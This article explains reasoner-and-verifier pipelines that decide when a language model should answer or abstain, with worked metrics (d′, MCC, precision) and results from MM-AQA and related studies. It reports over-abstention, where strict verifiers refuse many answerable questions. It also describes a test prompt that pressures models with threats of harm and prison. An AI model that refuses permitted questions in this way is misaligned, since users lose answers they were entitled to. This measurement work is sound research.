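# Reasoner and verifier pipelines for language-model answering: one check or several rounds, and when they abstain

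## How a second model checks an answer, and how abstention is scored

A language model usually answers a question whether or not it has grounds for the answer. Some question-answering systems therefore add a second model, the verifier, which checks the proposed answer and decides whether the user should see it. If the verifier rejects the answer, the system either declines to answer by replying "I don't know", which is called abstention, or has the first model try again. The first model is called the reasoner, though some papers call it the prover, generator or solver.

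Abstention is older than language models. In statistical classification, a "reject option" lets a classifier return no label when its best guess looks too unreliable. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and r for a refusal, with r between 0 and 1. The expected penalty for giving a label is then the probability of error, so the classifier should refuse whenever that probability exceeds r. A lower r means more refusals and, if the probability estimates are reasonably accurate, fewer errors among the remaining labels. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) credits El-Yaniv (2010) with formalising this trade-off between risk and coverage, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) with extending it to deep networks. The basic reject option assumes that every item has a correct label, but a question put to a language model may have no correct answer, which causes much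 of the difficulty in scoring these systems.

### The three verdicts

Madhusudhan and colleagues built a reasoner and verifier pipeline to test on MM-AQA, their benchmark of questions about images and documents, nearly half of which are unanswerable by design. The reasoner receives the question and the evidence and returns an answer with a justification. The verifier receives the same question and evidence, plus the reasoner's output, and returns one of three verdicts: approve, abstain, or request a revision. It may never supply its own answer. A third component, the orchestrator, passes messages between the two and ends the exchange, but does no reasoning.

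In an invented example, a question asks in which year a company's revenue first passed 50 million. A table in the company's report gives 38, 47, 52 and 61 million for 2018 to 2021. The reasoner skips a row and answers 2021.

In a sequential pipeline, each model runs once. The verifier finds the 52 in the row for 2020, so it cannot approve the answer "2021". This mode doesn't allow revision, so the verifier can only abstain, and the system replaces "2021" with "I don't know". This replacement is called an override. The user gets no answer, even though the table contains it.

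In an iterative pipeline, the verifier can return the answer for revision and point to the row for 2020. The reasoner uses this feedback to change its answer to 2020, and the verifier approves it in the second round. Madhusudhan and colleagues allow three rounds, and the system abstains if the verifier still rejects the answer in the third.

If the row for 2020 is blacked out, the document shows only that revenue passed 50 million in either 2020 or 2021. The reasoner again answers 2021. If the sequential verifier notices the gap, it abstains, and this time "I don't know" is the correct reply. The iterative verifier has conflicting instructions. The description of its role lets it abstain as soon as evidence is missing, but the decision rules in its prompt tell it to request a revision in every round before the last, just as it would for a wrong answer. A verifier that follows those rules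 exactly sends the reasoner back twice to look for a figure that is not there, and each return is another chance for an unsupported answer to be approved.

### Two grounds for one "no"

The two versions of the revenue question call for different objections. With the row blacked out, the question is unanswerable because the available evidence supports no single answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues also count a question as unanswerable when several answers are equally defensible. With the table intact, the question has an answer, but the reasoner got it wrong. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *answerability*, which is whether the question has an answer, from *legitimacy*, which is whether the passage and the question support the system's proposed answer.

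Some researchers build abstention around wrong answers only. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) considered three conditions under which a model might abstain: the knowledge is missing from its training data, its parameters do not encode the knowledge, or its answer would be incorrect. They chose the last because users deal only with a model's outputs. In one of their methods, other models comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model then accepts or rejects it. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a protocol with a similar aim for multiple-choice questions. Its verifier returns accept, challenge or reject, and the system withholds an answer because it looks unreliable, not because the question has no answer.

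The verifier of Madhusudhan and colleagues has to check both the question and the answer. Its prompt tells it to examine whether the evidence suffices, whether the question is ambiguous, whether the reasoning holds, and whether any stated confidence fits the evidence. A problem with either the question or the answer leads to the same verdict, under the general instruction that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". The verifier also writes an explanation, which could show which kind of problem it found, but the user sees "I don't know" in both cases and the scoring uses only that response.

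A second attempt may correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, but if the verifier has already detected that a question is unanswerable, trying again can at best end in the same abstention.

### Five outcomes

A scorer who knows which questions are answerable can sort every reply into one of five outcomes. On an answerable question, the system answers correctly, answers incorrectly, or abstains. On an unanswerable question, it abstains or answers anyway. The sorting depends a little on what counts as abstaining. Madhusudhan and colleagues search the reply for phrases from a fixed list. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for text-only models, uses a judge model, which also counts a reply as abstaining if it expresses high uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question.

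The table gives invented results for 100 questions, 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable, under three verifiers. The lenient and strict verifiers differ only in how readily they object. The sharp verifier is better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions.

| | Lenient | Strict | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 34 | 22 | 34 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Answerable, abstention | 8 | 25 | 8 |
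| Unanswerable, abstention | 25 | 42 | 42 |
| Unanswerable, answer | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct-abstention rate | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| False-abstention rate | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| Answerable accuracy | 68% | 44% | 68% |
| Coverage | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Precision | 51% | 67% | 68% |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The correct-abstention rate, which Madhusudhan and colleagues call UAC, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. For the lenient verifier, it is 25 of 50. The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the system abstains, 8 of 50. Answerable accuracy (their AAC) is the share of answerable questions that get a right answer, 34 of 50, so it counts an abstention as a failure. Coverage is the share of all questions that get an answer, right or wrong. The system gives 34 right and 8 wrong answers to answerable questions and answers 25 unanswerable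 ones, so coverage is 67 of 100. Precision is the share of those answers that are correct, 34 of 67. An answer to an unanswerable question is never correct, so it lowers precision. Sedoc and colleagues report coverage and precision for their protocol, and note that the literature calls the complement of precision selective risk.

Going from the lenient to the strict verifier raises the correct-abstention rate from 50% to 84% and precision from 51% to 67%. Either figure alone is misleading, because the strict verifier is no better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It abstains on 17 more of each. The sharp verifier also reaches a correct-abstention rate of 84%, but its false-abstention rate stays at 16%.

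When a verifier overrides a wrong answer to an answerable question, answerable accuracy does not change, because one failure replaces another. Only overriding a right answer lowers it. In the table, the strict verifier removes five wrong answers and twelve right ones, and the twelve right ones account for the whole 24-point drop.

A strict verifier can still be worth having, depending on what people ask. On the 100 questions, half of which are unanswerable, the strict system answers correctly or rightly abstains on 64, and the lenient one on 59. If only 10 were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, the strict system's total would be about 48 and the lenient one's about 66. Test sets in which half the questions are unanswerable therefore make strict verifiers look better than they would in use, if real users ask such questions less often.

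### Discrimination and d′

Discrimination is how well a system separates answerable from unanswerable questions, whatever its overall readiness to abstain. One measure of it comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for observers who must report whether a faint signal is present. Imagine that each question produces in the system a single number, the strength of the signs that it cannot be answered. Unanswerable questions tend to produce higher numbers, with some overlap, and the system abstains whenever the number passes a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both abstention rates together. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups of numbers, which the threshold does not affect:

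d′ = z(correct-abstention rate) − z(false-abstention rate)

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The lenient verifier has d′ = 0 − (−0.99) = 0.99, and the strict one has d′ = 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. A system that abstains by flipping a coin has equal rates and so a d′ of zero. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models act, describes d′ as the gap between the two distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion c as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. The criterion is minus half the sum of the two z scores, which gives 0.50 for the lenient verifier, which leans towards answering, and −0.50 for the strict one.

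Real systems also show threshold shifts as clean as the one in the invented example. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that operate software tools on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a flaw that should have stopped the model. Adding a stern instruction to check before acting raised correct abstention by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 79.0% to 92.9%, but it also raised false abstention from 18.8% to 40.7%, and d′ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had started out far too willing to act, the same instruction raised d′ from 1.49 to 1.90. A change of wording can therefore improve discrimination or merely shift the threshold, and the correct-abstention rate alone can't distinguish the two, since it rose in both cases. Even with 526 tasks, the 95% interval around the Opus baseline d′ ran from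 1.51 to 1.98, so small differences in d′ on tests of this size mean little.

The formula assumes that both groups of numbers follow normal distributions with the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small open models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to its correct and incorrect answers. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. This result can't be applied directly to answerable and unanswerable questions, but unequal spreads there would also distort d′. If the spread for answerable questions were 0.6 times that for unanswerable ones, moving the threshold so that false abstentions rose from 10% to 40% would lower d′ by about 0.4 with no change in the underlying separation. Cacioli uses measures that tolerate unequal spreads, including the area under the curve that traces both rates across all thresholds. These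 measures require results at several thresholds, but a pipeline that only approves or abstains yields one pair of rates. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% also give infinite z scores. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies a standard correction to keep the estimates finite.

As defined here, d′ also has a limit that no correction removes. It scores abstentions only by whether the question was answerable, so it penalises a verifier for catching wrong answers to answerable questions. Suppose the lenient verifier in the table also replaced its 8 wrong answers to answerable questions with abstentions and changed nothing else. Precision would rise from 51% to 58%, and answerable accuracy would stay at 68% because no right answers would be lost. Yet the false-abstention rate would double to 32%, and d′ would fall from 0.99 to 0.47. A fall in d′ is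 a problem only if right answers were also lost, so d′ needs to be read alongside answerable accuracy.

### Read + Verify

The checking step came into this field through reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a passage by extracting part of its text. SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 dataset, added 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer. Crowd workers wrote each one with a plausible wrong answer in mind. For example, a question might ask about the decline of rainforests when the passage describes their spread.

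Hu and colleagues use two trained networks, a reader and a verifier, both small by today's standards. The reader extracts a candidate answer for every question, even those that have no answer, and estimates the probability that no answer exists. The verifier compares the question with the one sentence that contains the candidate and also estimates that probability. The system averages the two estimates and abstains if the average exceeds a threshold.

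With the verifier, accuracy at detecting unanswerable questions rose from 73.1% to 77.1%. Hu and colleagues also published the share of questions in each of the five outcomes, so the measures above can be calculated. The correct-abstention rate fell from 79.6% to 76.4%, but the false-abstention rate fell much further, from 34.1% to 22.6%, so d′ rose from 1.24 to 1.47. Answerable accuracy rose from 54% to 61%, while precision fell from 63% to 60% because the system answered more questions. Judged only by correct abstentions or precision, the verifier made the system worse. It helped by recognising answerable questions that the reader would have declined, which is also how Hu and colleagues interpret their results. With a stronger reader, d′ rose less, from 1.48 to 1.60. Hu and colleagues chose the threshold on the same development questions, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

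*Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) uses a different form of the two steps. A quick reading gives an initial judgment, and an intensive reading verifies the answer and makes the final prediction.

Averaging two probabilities lets the verifier raise or lower the result. In a sequential pipeline of language models, the verifier can turn an answer into an abstention but not the reverse, so for a given set of reasoner outputs, the correct-abstention and false-abstention rates can only rise or stay the same. Any verifier that rejects any answers is therefore almost certain to raise the correct-abstention rate. The evidence that it can distinguish answers that should be withheld from those that should not is how much less the false-abstention rate rises.

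## One check on questions made unanswerable: the MM-AQA experiment

MM-AQA contains 2,079 questions about images and documents, 942 of which cannot be answered from the evidence. Madhusudhan and colleagues made those 942 by altering answerable questions, so they know the correct response to every item. They ran three models on the whole set, first alone and then in the reasoner and verifier pipeline, to see whether a check makes a system decline the unanswerable questions and still answer the rest.

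### How a question loses its answer

The image set has 553 questions from MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions with diagrams and photographs. Madhusudhan and colleagues kept only the science, engineering and mathematics questions, because these most often depend on the picture. The document set has 1,526 questions from MMLongBench-Doc about long reports and papers. About 45% of the questions in each set are unanswerable (253 in the image set and 689 in the document set).

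There are 22 kinds of alteration. One document question is about Netflix's operating leases in the 2015 financial year. The altered version changes the year to 2031 and leaves the report as it was. Other alterations damage the evidence and leave the question unchanged. A program hides half of the pages that hold the answer and crops the other half, or blurs a chart, or erases the numbers in a table. In the image set, the program covers at least 70% of the picture with black rectangles or darkens it until nothing is legible. A language model rewrites some questions to mention an object that isn't in the picture, or to make two conventions apply that give different results. The program chooses the alteration to suit the question, so it never blacks out a picture that isn't needed to solve a problem stated in words.

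MMLongBench-Doc already had unanswerable questions. *TAEC* (2026), which tests a document-search system on the same collection, counts 244 among 1,091. MM-AQA doesn't use them, since all 689 of its unanswerable items come from its four families of document alteration. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to deliberately altered documents, and provides little evidence about how they respond when people happen to ask a question of the wrong document.

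An altered question can remain answerable if a crop misses the part of the diagram that matters or the surrounding text gives away an erased number. To catch such cases, Madhusudhan and colleagues first had a vision-language model try to answer each altered question, and threw out those it answered with medium or high confidence. Two further models then judged whether each remaining question was answerable. Questions that both called unanswerable went into the test, and people settled disagreements. If both models called a question answerable, the program tried another alteration, up to five times. The process discarded 12% of the image items and 17% of the document items. Three annotators then examined a sample of 200 items from each set and confirmed 98% of the unanswerable ones.

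Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge that the checking models came from the same family as models they later evaluated. This probably makes the verifier look better than it is. The filter kept questions that such models recognise as unanswerable when asked to judge, and dropped many that they wrongly judge answerable. A verifier does nearly the same job as the filter, so it has an advantage on the unanswerable half of the test. The human sample shows that the remaining items are sound, but the harder ones that the filter removed are still missing.

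### The two prompts and the verifier's rule

The three models are OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each received two prompts. The normal prompt calls for a careful answer with an explanation and doesn't mention declining. The closest it comes is "If you can clearly answer the question, give a direct answer." The strong prompt adds a warning that any wrong answer can have "extreme negative impacts", a claim that the prompt's author will go to prison for building a poor system, and an instruction to reply "I Don't Know" unless the model is "super confident". Madhusudhan and colleagues combined each prompt with three styles of reply (a plain answer, an answer with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and an answer after step-by-step reasoning), which made six versions for each model. Answers with a confidence score of 3 or less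 counted as abstentions.

In the pipeline, the reasoner gets one of these six prompts. The verifier has its own prompt, which describes it as a gatekeeper and includes instructions to look actively for flaws. Its checklist includes whether every necessary visual element is visible, clear and unobstructed, which nearly lists the masks and blurs in the benchmark. A lone model with the normal prompt gets no such checklist, so some of the pipeline's gain may come from the checklist rather than the second call.

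The sequential verifier uses one verdict to decide whether to abstain, both when an answer is wrong and when evidence is missing, but detecting these two problems may require different information. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared correct answers, wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A model's confidence in its answer, taken from the probabilities of its words, separated correct answers from the other two groups but hardly separated those groups from each other. Signals from the model's internal activations set unanswerable questions apart but grouped right and wrong answers together. When Wagner capped each kind of error for an 8-billion-parameter model, one threshold on confidence kept 31% of correct answers, while two thresholds, one for each signal, kept 75%.

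Asking for the second signal in words worked much less well. One model was prompted to check the premises of real questions from an internet forum, some of which rested on a false assumption, and it challenged 57% of the questions whose premises were sound. These models are small and checked their own questions without a document, but the failure resembles what a strict verifier does in MM-AQA.

### More abstentions of both kinds

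Without the verifier and with the normal prompt, the models rarely abstained. On the document set, Sonnet abstained on 17% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen on 4% and GPT-5 on 2%. On the image set, no model abstained on more than 5%. Adding the verifier, with the same prompt for the reasoner, raised the document-set rates to 85% for Sonnet, 64% for Qwen and 69% for GPT-5. Across all versions, the verifier overrode between 27% and 52% of the reasoner's outputs. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the verifier enforces abstention and that the rate falls to single digits without it.

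That last claim holds only for the normal prompt, and even there Sonnet's 17% is an exception. The paragraph of threats in the strong prompt had much of the same effect as adding a verifier, but in one call. With that prompt and no verifier, Sonnet abstained on 71% of the unanswerable document questions, GPT-5 on 54% and Qwen on 38%.

The published tables give overall abstention rates but not false abstentions, which can be found by subtraction. With the strong prompt and plain answers, the Sonnet pipeline abstained on 1,027 (67.3%) of the 1,526 document questions, including 650 (94.3%) of the 689 unanswerable ones. The other 377 abstentions were on the 837 answerable questions, for a false-abstention rate of 45%. The same subtraction gives the rest of the table, where each pair shows the value for the model alone, then for the model with a verifier. The d′ values are also derived, not published.

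| Strong prompt, plain answers | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Sonnet 4.5 | 42% → 90% | 5% → 50% | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Images, GPT-5 | 37% → 64% | 11% → 23% | 0.9 → 1.1 |
| Documents, Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 94% | 9% → 45% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Documents, GPT-5 | 54% → 75% | 7% → 21% | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Documents, Qwen 2.5 | 38% → 75% | 7% → 36% | 1.2 → 1.0 |

Only GPT-5 on the image set became better at telling the two kinds of question apart; d′ fell in the other four rows. All five changes are small, and each is less than twice its standard error if the runs count as independent samples. The safest reading is that the verifier moved the threshold a lot but had little effect on discrimination.

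The verifier looks better with the normal prompt. On the document set, adding the verifier raised d′ from 0.5 to 1.3 for GPT-5 and from 0.5 to 0.8 for Qwen, and left Sonnet's at 1.2. The baselines are uncertain, because GPT-5 without the verifier made only about five false abstentions in 837 questions, and the assumption of equal spreads matters most at such extreme rates. Even if the gains are real, the strong prompt without a verifier reached 1.9 for Sonnet, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 1.2 for Qwen, each higher than the pipeline reached for the same model with either prompt.

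Sonnet's results with the normal prompt also show why the override rate alone is not enough to judge a verifier. Sonnet alone answered about 563 of the 1,526 document questions correctly. A perfect verifier would keep those answers and withhold the rest, so the system would abstain on 63% of the questions. The real pipeline abstained on 62%, almost exactly the ideal rate, but it lost about 177 right answers and let about 198 wrong ones through.

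### What the verifier removed

d′ counts the removal of a wrong answer to a sound question as a mistake, so it understates the performance of a verifier that follows its instructions. The document results with the strong prompt allow a fuller account, but they compare separate runs, so the differences show net changes rather than individual overrides.

With GPT-5, the pipeline gave about 261 fewer answers than the model alone. About 145 of these would have gone to unanswerable questions, 84 would have been wrong answers to answerable ones, and 33 would have been right. Seven in eight were worth withholding, and only one in eight would have been right, compared with 47% of the model's answers overall. The verifier chose well which answers to withhold, and d′ fell slightly only because it penalizes withholding the 84 wrong answers to answerable questions.

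Sonnet's verifier removed about 458 answers, of which 161 (35%) were right. If it had withheld answers at random, 57% of them would have been right. Even so, Sonnet's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 65% to 45%, while GPT-5's fell only from 61% to 57%. For Qwen, about 143 of 496 removed answers were right, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60% to 43%.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the image set with the strong prompt, Sonnet alone answered 78% of the questions, and about 41% of its answers were right. With the verifier, it answered 32%, and about 63% were right. The check therefore reduced the number of right answers by about 70 and the number of wrong ones by about 190. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, the check raises the total score when 190c is more than 70, which means c must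 be above about 0.37. That threshold is low for a medical or legal question, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than a right one does good. On the document set, the break-even value of c was about 0.14 for GPT-5, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.54 for Sonnet, not counting the cost of the second call.

These thresholds depend on a test in which almost half the questions are unanswerable. If only one in ten were, and Sonnet's rates on the image set stayed the same, the check would remove about 21 right answers and prevent about 24 wrong ones in every 100 questions. For the check to be worthwhile, the penalty for a wrong answer would then have to be nearly 0.9 times the credit for a right one.

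### The correlation score and the cheaper alternatives

Madhusudhan and colleagues rank the systems by an adapted Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. In its usual form, it measures how well a yes-or-no prediction matches a yes-or-no truth, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Write R for right answers, C for correct abstentions, F for false abstentions and W for wrong answers, including every answer to an unanswerable question. Their version is

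MCC = (R × C − W × F) / √((R + W)(R + F)(C + W)(C + F))

When a verifier replaces a wrong answer to an answerable question with an abstention, the item moves from one kind of error (W) to another (F). The score therefore does not consistently improve when the verifier catches wrong answers.

A score of zero also doesn't correspond to chance, although the paper lists 0.000 for a system that abstains at random half the time. On the image set, such a system would have about 90 right answers, 124 correct abstentions, 150 false abstentions and 189 wrong answers, which gives a score of −0.23 under the formula. On the document set, the score would be −0.16. The same formula reproduces the published scores for Sonnet on documents, 0.430 alone and 0.383 with the verifier, so the error seems to be in the random entry. The Qwen pipeline's score of −0.005 on the image set is therefore some way above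 chance.

Each system's score is its best across the six prompt versions, chosen on the test questions themselves. Sonnet alone had the highest average over the two sets, at 0.344. GPT-5 averaged higher in the sequential pipeline than alone, but only because of the image set. On documents, the pipeline scored 0.321 and the model alone scored 0.331. Adding a verifier also raised Sonnet's image score, from 0.261 to 0.283, but lowered its document score. Qwen did worse with a verifier on both sets. A version with up to three rounds did not beat the single check overall.

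The paper also tests several ways for Sonnet alone to decide when to abstain, all with the normal prompt. The best on the image set is a single instruction to work out what evidence is present and what is missing before deciding whether to answer. With it, Sonnet abstained on 63% of the unanswerable questions and answered 64% of the answerable ones correctly, for an MCC of 0.334. That score implies a false-abstention rate of about 13% and a d′ of 1.4. The Sonnet pipeline abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, between 75% and 92% depending on the prompt, but answered only 36% to 40% of the answerable ones correctly.

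This raises the break-even point in the earlier example. Compared with the strong prompt alone, Sonnet's verifier was worth using on images once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 0.37 of the credit for a right one. Compared with the evidence-first instruction, the same pipeline gives about 83 fewer right answers and 96 fewer wrong ones, so the break-even penalty rises to almost 0.9. The instruction did less well on documents, where accuracy on answerable questions fell to 46%, much as it did with the verifier, and the MCC of 0.284 was below the pipeline's 0.383.

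Stated confidence shows the opposite pattern. In this method, the system abstains when the model rates its confidence in its own answer at or below a cut-off on the five-point scale. On documents, a cut-off of 4 produced 77% correct abstentions and, by the same subtraction as before, 19% false ones, with 60% accuracy on answerable questions. The pipeline with the same prompt produced 85% correct and 42% false abstentions, with 46% accuracy. Cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4 all gave a d′ of about 1.6, as expected if the cut-off changes how often the system abstains but not how well confidence separates answerable from unanswerable questions. On images, Sonnet was confident about nearly everything. The cut-off with the best MCC caught 14 of 253 unanswerable questions, and stricter cut-offs gave a d′ between 0.6 and 0.9. Madhusudhan and colleagues chose the best cut-off using the test questions, so a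 fresh test might give slightly lower figures.

Self-consistency was the weakest of these methods on the image set. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and the system abstains if no answer gets more than five votes. Sonnet abstained on only 17% of the unanswerable image questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones dropped to 49%. The system can fail to abstain when a blurred diagram leads the model to the same wrong guess each time, and it can abstain on a hard but answerable question because the ten attempts differ.

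All these scores are far below the paper's estimate for human experts, 0.83. Madhusudhan and colleagues calculated that estimate from assumptions, without testing anyone. For image questions, they took the published accuracy of college seniors on MMMU and scaled it to science subjects using model scores, which gave 78.9%. For documents, they assumed 90%, citing human results on similar tests. They also assumed that experts abstain on 98.5% of unanswerable questions and never abstain on an answerable one. Changing the image accuracy within the range they considered plausible moves the average between 0.79 and 0.87. The gap to the best system, about 0.49, remains large across that range, but how people would actually score on these questions is unknown.

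### Which kinds of damage the models notice

The breakdown by type of alteration comes from only one configuration, Sonnet 4.5 on its own with the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning. Madhusudhan and colleagues chose it because the pipelines abstained so often that differences between the types would have been smaller.

| Alteration | Questions | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: evidence removed | 354 | 86% |
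| Documents: evidence corrupted | 196 | 71% |
| Documents: question beyond the document's scope, or decoy rows added | 54 | 65% |
| Documents: contradictory caption added | 85 | 38% |
| Images: question made impossible | 65 | 78% |
| Images: several readings possible | 48 | 46% |
| Images: picture darkened, blurred or barred | 60 | 43% |
| Images: part of the picture missing | 80 | 26% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the order to how obvious the damage is. A missing page, or a question about something plainly absent from the picture, is easy to recognize as a problem, but a model may still try to fill in the missing pieces of a diagram. The groups are small, and the standard errors for the contradictory captions and the missing image parts are about five points, so only the large gaps in the table mean much.

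The scoring of the contradictory captions is also open to dispute. In the paper's example, a question asks for the colour of a layer in a figure, and a note after the question claims that a later revision printed it in grey. The figure in the document is still in colour. A careful reader could reasonably trust the figure, report the colour and mention the note, but the scoring would mark that as a failure. The label may be disputable in some of the 62% of cases in which Sonnet answered.

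With the verifier and the same prompt, Sonnet missed about 33 of the 689 unanswerable document questions. Without the verifier, it missed about 53 of the 85 that had contradictory captions. Even if all the pipeline's misses were among those 85, the verifier must have stopped at least 20 that Sonnet alone would have answered. The verifier can evidently recognise some conflicts, but the published results don't show how often it objected to an answerable question because of a conflict that wasn't there.

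The difficulties rank in much the same order in other tests. In Liu and colleagues' software tasks, conflicting evidence was the hardest category for 17 frontier models. On average, they handled both the sound and the flawed version of a task correctly in 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence, compared with 67% when the necessary tool was missing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave vision-language models instructions for a robot and a picture of its surroundings. The models declined 41.3% of the instructions that named an object not in the picture, but only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object, because they tended to pick one and proceed.

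### Newer models and a test with the evidence withheld

The specific rates above may well be out of date, because MM-AQA's models date from 2025 and no one seems to have rerun the experiment on their successors. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, and by the following July it had also released Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tests all three.

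The tendency to answer anyway has lasted longer. No model tested by Liu and colleagues handled both halves of more than 60% of the pairs, and the best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models abstained less often when they were allowed to reason more.

The closest test of an added check on newer models concerns fact-checking. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 300 claims with passages of evidence. In one setup, a single judge read everything and returned a verdict or declared the evidence insufficient. In the other, called a Tribunal, two roles quote passages for or against the claim, and an auditor decides what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it is meant to support. If the auditor accepts nothing, the system abstains, and nothing goes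 back for revision. The researchers then removed the relevant evidence, leaving only passages written for other claims, so the right response was almost always to abstain.

With Qwen 3.5 9B in every role, the Tribunal left 87% of the claims undecided when the evidence was missing, and the single judge left 86%. When the evidence was there, the Tribunal left 45% undecided and the judge 32%. These shares are derived from the published counts and include a few failed runs. Fact-checkers had marked 45 of the 300 claims as lacking enough information even with the evidence, so some of those abstentions were correct. The extra roles barely increased abstention when it was needed, and they led to many fewer verdicts when it was not. The Tribunal returned 164 correct verdicts and the judge 186, although when the Tribunal did decide a claim, it was right slightly more often, 78% against 75%.

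A larger auditor, Qwen 3.5 27B, left 92% undecided without the evidence and 50% with it. The same model as a single judge left 93% and 51% undecided, so using a model that decides less readily for one call had nearly the same effect as using it as the auditor. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their systems differed mainly in how readily they decided, and did not separate cases with the evidence from cases without it. They are cautious about attributing the results to model size, because they wrote the judge's prompt for the 9B model and other work has found that larger models answer more readily on thin evidence.

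Smaller systems show a similar tradeoff. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) added a verifier to question-answering models on a Raspberry Pi to check whether the retrieved passages support each answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the verifier raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 5 percentage points and lowered correct answers by 5 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, abstention rose 3 points and correct answers fell 7. The systems already had other safeguards, so the verifier had fewer errors left to catch than in MM-AQA.

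A verifier's performance also depends on what information it receives. *Semantic Flip* (2026) placed a check after the answer in a system that answers questions about a robot's surroundings. A text-only check flagged 96% of the questions that the system should have refused and passed 39% of the legitimate ones. A vision-language model with access to the camera frames did better because it had more information, flagging 98% and passing 61%. MM-AQA's verifier has no such advantage over its reasoner, because both receive the same images and pages.

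A check can also be useful without the power to withhold an answer. Pavlíček and colleagues tried using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one and the judge's verdict otherwise. This raised the 9B judge from 186 correct verdicts to 195, but taking the majority of five verdicts from the same judge gave 196 with similar compute. Larger judges gained more from the combination, up to 10 percentage points. When the relevant evidence was missing, however, the combination made the 9B judge 5 points worse, because the Tribunal sometimes treated a passage about something else as support.

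## Retrying until the verifier approves: the arithmetic and a test on code

A system can try again after a failed check instead of abstaining. In the simplest version, the reasoner generates each answer without seeing earlier ones, and the system returns the first answer the verifier approves. If none of K answers passes, the system abstains. This version is simple enough that we can calculate by hand how much retrying gains on answerable questions and loses on unanswerable ones.

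### Redrawing until an answer passes

Let p be the chance that the reasoner's answer is right, t the chance that the verifier approves a right answer, and f the chance of false approval. On an answerable question, one try produces an approved right answer with probability pt and an approved wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of approved answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

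The number of tries does not appear in this formula, which *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also derives. A second try happens only after a rejection and has the same chances as the first, so extra tries add right and wrong approved answers in the same proportion as the first try does. They only make it more likely that the verifier approves an answer.

On an unanswerable question every answer is wrong. If the reasoner never abstains on its own, the system gives an answer within K tries with probability

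1 − (1 − f)^K

which approaches 1 as K grows, however small f is, provided it isn't zero.

The table gives the results for one, three and ten tries when p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. The last column is for a different rule, which requires a single answer to pass three independent checks. The precision figures are calculated on the assumption that half the questions are unanswerable.

| | One try | Three tries | Ten tries | One answer, three checks |
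|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-abstention rate | 80% | 51% | 11% | 99% |
| False-abstention rate | 38% | 5% | under 0.1% | 56% |
| Answerable accuracy | 54% | 82% | 87% | 44% |
| Precision | 66% | 57% | 46% | 98% |
| d′ | 1.15 | 1.63 | 2.59 | 2.26 |

In each of the first three columns, 87% of approved answers to answerable questions are right. Precision falls because the later tries go mostly to unanswerable questions. After two tries, 64% of the unanswerable questions still have no approved answer, compared with 14% of the answerable ones, so about four in five of the questions that reach a third try are unanswerable. If one question in ten were unanswerable, precision would fall only from 84% after one try to 82% after three.

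d′ rises even though precision falls, because each fresh answer provides some evidence about whether the question is answerable. The verifier approves 62% of answers to answerable questions and 20% of answers to unanswerable ones. Stopping at the first approval uses that evidence only to answer more often. If the system drew three answers and abstained unless at least two passed, it would abstain correctly on 90% of unanswerable questions and falsely on 32% of answerable ones. Both rates are better than with a single try.

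### Making one answer pass every check

The rule in the last column of the table keeps the answer fixed and repeats the check. A wrong answer passes three independent checks with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the pipeline returns almost no answers to unanswerable questions. A right answer passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so accuracy on answerable questions drops from 54% to 44%.

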